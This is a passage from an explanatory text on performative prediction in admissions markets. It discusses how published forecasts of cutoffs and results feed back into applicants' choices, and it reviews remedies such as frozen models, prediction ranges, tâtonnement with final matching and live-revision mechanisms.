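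Random variation causes a less obvious error. Suppose forecasts have no effect, and applications to each programme vary by chance around a fixed average. A more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually busy one, so rises tend to come before falls. An analyst who pooled hundreds of programmes using Hardt's formula would get an estimate of about −0.5, even though the true value is zero. Adding more programmes would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Hardt's proof assumes that each forecast captures the exact average outcome, which is reasonable for a video platform with millions of users but not for a programme with 55 applicants.

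Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, look for a way to estimate a platform's effect when nobody can run an experiment. Outside investigators, for instance, usually cannot change what a platform shows people. Estimating the effect is difficult because the platform's actions depend on what people did before. If a site always forecasts last year's number of applications, two programmes with the same number last year get the same forecast, so an analyst cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of last year's popularity.

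They prove that outside shocks to demand in two successive rounds solve the problem, provided that the shocks affect the later actions of the platform's algorithm. Suppose each new forecast is the average of the last forecast and the last number of applications. Two programmes each received 60 applications last year, but the first had a forecast of 40 and the second had a forecast of 80, because a television series had made the second one fashionable the year before. Their new forecasts are 50 and 70. Since they received the same number of applications last year, any difference this year should come from the forecasts. If the programme with the higher forecast gets 10 fewer applications, b is −10/20, or −0.5.

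This comparison assumes that the latest round contains everything about the past that matters. It fails if some students still remember the television series. Cheng and colleagues tried out the assumption on avocado prices and sales in the United States from 2015 to 2018, with price as the platform's action. When they controlled for sales in only the latest period, sales were about 15 per cent lower when prices were high. When they controlled for nine periods, about a quarter of the data had no high-price case to compare with. Assuming a short memory therefore makes the estimate possible, but the assumption may not hold for families choosing a school. A market that runs once a year would also need many programmes that respond in much the same way.

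### Training only on data from before the announcement

The simplest way to break the loop is to stop retraining the predictor. Using only records from before the district announced the predictor makes the market what Ionescu and colleagues call "interaction-proof". The cutoff is the announcement date because a school that hears about the plan early could start shaping the data.

Applicants still react to a frozen forecast. With s = 85 and b = −0.5, a forecast frozen at 50 would bring 60 applications every year. The swings would stop, but the error of 10 would remain. Freezing therefore suits forecasts of exam results better than forecasts of cutoffs or crowds.

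If the model is frozen, its data become outdated, even for exam results. A new school has no record, and a school that improves its teaching gets no credit, so freezing removes the incentive to teach better along with the bad incentive. A permanently frozen model also could not adapt to a shock like the pandemic, which probably weakened the Swiss refugee tool.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for the original model. It proves an upper limit on a model's error across a whole population when the model has learned from a sample that reacted to its forecasts. The limit rises with the share of the sample that reacted, and a larger sample does not bring it down to zero unless that share also shrinks to zero. In the worst case, people in the sample do what the model forecasts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model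 looks excellent on the sample but fails when an agency uses it more widely.

Rodemann and colleagues give an illustration using German labour-market records. An employment office may send people to job training if a model predicts that they will be out of work for a long time. If the training works, the prediction will be wrong. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3 per cent, had some change in their records 14 days later. From this the researchers calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that a retrained model's error on the population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30. The people whose records changed account for 0.29 of that limit, and the limited sample size for 0.01. On the same scale, a model that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance has an error of 0.69, so a gap of 0.30 would be large.

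They also simulated an office that sent between 1 and 50 per cent of 41,585 newly unemployed people to training, starting with those at highest risk. They assumed everyone who got training found work. The more people the office trained, the less it could guarantee about the accuracy of the next model it learned from their records.

This result describes the worst case, and the real error could be much smaller. If training always led to a job, an office that recorded who had been trained could predict their results perfectly. The 3 per cent is also a stand-in, because the records do not show what predictions people received, and their circumstances may have changed for other reasons.

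Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the original model for forecasts and using later data to estimate how strongly people react. This is sensible when the forecasts are the main cause of change in the population. After a pandemic or an exam reform, the original model could easily be the worst one available. An employment office should not withhold useful training to keep its data clean, but it could train a random selection of people near the borderline and compare them with those not selected.

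### Giving schools less reason to steer

A school has less reason to mislead a predictor if it can get the students it wants openly. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, replacing the lottery with the schools' own rankings could remove the incentive for neglect, except where schools could hope to stay empty.

The expensive students would lose out, because they would have to take whatever places were left. Many districts use lotteries to stop schools from selecting the easiest students, and would not want to give up the lotteries.

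Paying schools could achieve the same thing with less unfairness. In the two-school model, fully helping an expensive student costs a school 3/4. If the district paid schools 3/4 for each expensive student they admitted, both kinds of student would be equally attractive, and schools would not benefit from even a small cut in help. With a smaller payment, they would still benefit from some small cuts.

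Ionescu and colleagues also suggest limiting the influence of outcome forecasts. A site could show the forecasts below other information, such as distance and subjects, or include them in a broader score. If families gave the forecasts half as much weight, b would roughly halve. Changing b from −1.5 to −0.75, for example, would make growing swings die out.

Giving the forecasts less weight would cause families to lose some good advice. Suppose a student values school A at 80 and school B at 70, but the model correctly predicts that she would get 60 at A and 90 at B. If she gives the forecast half the weight, her values become 70 and 80, and she chooses B. If she gives it a fifth of the weight, they become 76 and 74, so she stays with A and loses 30 marks. Reducing the weight is worthwhile only where the forecasts are poor or the feedback is doing real harm. It is also hard to enforce, because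 the site can't control how much families believe the forecasts it displays.

### Publishing ranges

A site could also publish a range instead of a single number. Someone who reads that the cutoff will probably fall between 580 and 620 has less reason to drop a programme over a difference of 5 points. New York City already does something like this by describing chances of admission as low, medium or high. The drawback of broad categories is that when a programme moves from "medium" to "high", everyone near the boundary gets a different message at once, and many may react together.

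A range is useful only if it reflects the uncertainty accurately. Conformal prediction is a common way to construct one. The analyst checks the model's errors on recent cases that it was not trained on, then makes the range just wide enough to contain, say, 90 per cent of the results. The same percentage should hold for new cases if they come from the same population as the recent ones, but that condition may fail if people react to the forecasts.

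*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies prediction ranges that must be valid at the performatively stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model. Its measure of sensitivity, L, is the most that the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. If L is 1 or more, no method using a limited amount of data can guarantee valid ranges in every such market unless its ranges include every possible result.

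If the pass rate always comes out slightly above the forecast on one course and slightly below it on another, retraining moves the first towards a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent and the second towards nearly zero. In any one round the two courses look almost the same, and if the difference is small enough, no one can tell them apart from the available data. A prediction that has to be right for students on both courses must therefore allow for both passing and failing.

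When L is below 1, valid ranges are possible but need roughly 1 / (1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend retraining until the model is close to the stable point before setting the range with fresh results. The guarantee weakens by at most L times the model's remaining distance from the stable point. At L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.04, a 90 per cent range would still contain at least 88 per cent of the results.

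An online lender could perhaps collect 100 times as much data, but a school market with one intake a year could not. The result also concerns only whether ranges are valid. To test whether they calm people down, a field experiment could show ranges to randomly chosen districts and single numbers to the rest.

### Finding this year's figures during the round

Much of the trouble comes from delay, because applicants react together to last year's figures and find out that they overreacted only after the round is over. A market could instead let them react to current demand, as Chile's live risk warnings do to some extent. This helps only with forecasts of outcomes that the round itself decides, such as cutoffs, and not with forecasts of exam results, which arrive too late.

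Under deferred acceptance with lists of any length, students do not need to forecast the cutoffs, because the procedure calculates them from the lists. But students may care who their classmates will be, which depends on the assignment itself. In New South Wales, Australia, applicants see a figure for each university programme that roughly corresponds to the median exam score of last year's intake, and are advised to use it as a guide. Cox, Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Preferences in Centralized School Choice Markets*, found that students tend to move a programme down their lists if this figure is above their own score. Students cannot say on a rank-order list that they want a programme unless the other students are much stronger than they are.

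*Do Peer Preferences Matter in School Choice Market Design?* (Cox, Pakzad-Hurson and Fonseca, 2021), an earlier version of the work, lists three weaknesses of relying on last year's intake. The figures may cycle forever. Even if they settle, every intake before then gets an unstable matching. The old figures also become less useful whenever programmes open or close.

Their alternative is called tâtonnement with final matching. *Tâtonnement*, French for "groping", is an economist's term for trying out prices until supply meets demand. Here the trial figures describe the students at each programme, and the search takes place within one year's applicants:

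1. The organisers draw up a large set of possible figures for all the programmes. They also divide the applicants at random into many small groups, each with its own share of the places.
2. They show one group a trial set of figures, collect its lists and run the matching procedure for that group alone.
3. If the students matched to each programme differ much from what the figures said, the organisers discard those figures and try another set on the next group.
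4. Once the result is close to the figures shown, they show those figures to all applicants, collect everyone's lists and run the final match.

Suppose a programme's median score is 1500 − 1.5 × the figure shown. The first group sees 560 and has a median of 660, the second sees 580 and has a median of 630, and the third sees 600 and has a median of 600. The search then stops, and everyone sees 600. Year-to-year adjustment would never reach this figure, because the swings grow at b = −1.5. The search reaches it because it tests each figure directly instead of using one result as the next forecast.

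Cox and colleagues prove that if the trial figures are close enough together, the search ends with an approximately stable matching. Hardly anyone can gain much by submitting a false list. With enough groups, nobody has to submit more than two lists, and almost everyone submits only one.

The proofs assume very many students and few programmes. The main practical obstacle is the number of programmes, because 20 programmes with 10 possible medians each give 10²⁰ combinations. Many of these would be impossible, since the best students cannot attend every programme, but far too many would remain to test one by one. Small groups would also give unreliable medians. If no trial medians come close enough, the formal rule leaves every student without a place, so a real system would need a fallback.

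Cox and colleagues describe a simpler variant that avoids the long list of trial figures. Each group sees the result from the group before it, and the search stops when two results in a row are close. This compresses years of ordinary retraining into a single admissions round, but the search may never stop if the feedback is too strong. A market could make stopping more likely by showing each group the average of the last two results, for the same reason that two-year averaging dampens a cycle. Neither version seems to have been tested with real applicants, though Cox and colleagues consider their procedure a fairly small change to systems already in use in China, Brazil, Germany and Tunisia.

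### Letting everyone revise at once

Those existing systems show applicants the current state of the competition while they can still change their choices. *Time constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* compares four of them:

| Place | Used for | Time allowed | What applicants see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Universities | 5 days | Cutoffs |
| Germany | Universities | 31 days | Their own rank at each university they applied to |
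| Inner Mongolia, China | Universities | 11 hours | Cutoffs, and their own rank at their first choice |
| Wake County, North Carolina | Schools | 2 weeks | Number of first-choice applicants |

Economists have designed a more orderly version called iterative deferred acceptance. It works like deferred acceptance, except that students choose where to apply one step at a time instead of submitting a list. Universities publish their cutoffs after each step, and a student without a provisional place applies to a university whose cutoff she reaches. A student who holds a provisional place cannot move unless that university rejects her.

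In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, North would publish a cutoff of 80 after the first step and South would publish 75. Ana, rejected by North, would see that her South score of 85 is high enough and apply there. The remaining steps would also follow the original example, and all three students would get the same assignments as under deferred acceptance.

The rule against moving makes the published cutoffs reliable, so students don't need last year's figures. A full university replaces a student only with a stronger one, so its cutoff can rise but never fall. A student below the current cutoff can therefore rule out that university. Stronger applicants may still displace a student above it, but she can then apply elsewhere.

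Inner Mongolia's system lets applicants switch freely until the deadline, so cutoffs can fall as well as rise. A student with a very high score could therefore bluff by applying to a programme she does not want, raising its cutoff and deterring others. If she left just before the deadline, a friend with a lower score could take the place. Iterative deferred acceptance prevents this because she could not leave.

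Even honest applicants can run out of time. Suppose a student is 98th in line for 100 places two minutes before the deadline. Three stronger students who have just lost their places elsewhere switch to her programme, and she drops to 101st. If she needs three minutes to find another programme, she ends up without a place. The matching is then unstable if a university she would have accepted is admitting students with lower scores. If she moves in time, she may displace someone else, who then has even less time to react.

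*Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (Chen, Pereyra and Zhu, 2022) shows theoretically that time limits can make such a system's outcome worse than that of deferred acceptance. It also presents evidence that time limits can keep Inner Mongolia's system from reaching a stable matching, and that this benefits some students at the expense of others.

Gong and Liang, in *A Dynamic Matching Mechanism for College Admissions*, study a live system where all universities rank students in the same order, as when only exam scores count. They prove that the outcome is almost certain to be stable and efficient if students act rationally and have enough chances to revise. With realistic limits, they expected the outcome to be less stable than under deferred acceptance, and they confirmed this in a simple laboratory market.

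Live revision spares students from guessing this year's cutoffs, but they must revise their choices before time runs out. That may still be an improvement where students can submit only a few choices and would otherwise rely on last year's figures. If a market can accept long lists, deferred acceptance offers the same benefit without the time pressure, because the computer makes every revision on the student's behalf and stops only when no revisions remain.

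Live information is most valuable where a list cannot express what students want, as with preferences about classmates. Such a market could open with a period of live figures and finish with full lists and deferred acceptance. But if early choices do not count, students can bluff without consequence. Cox and colleagues' procedure reduces this risk by taking its trial figures from small random groups. One student's list makes little difference in these groups, and students do not know in advance whether their group will decide the final figures.
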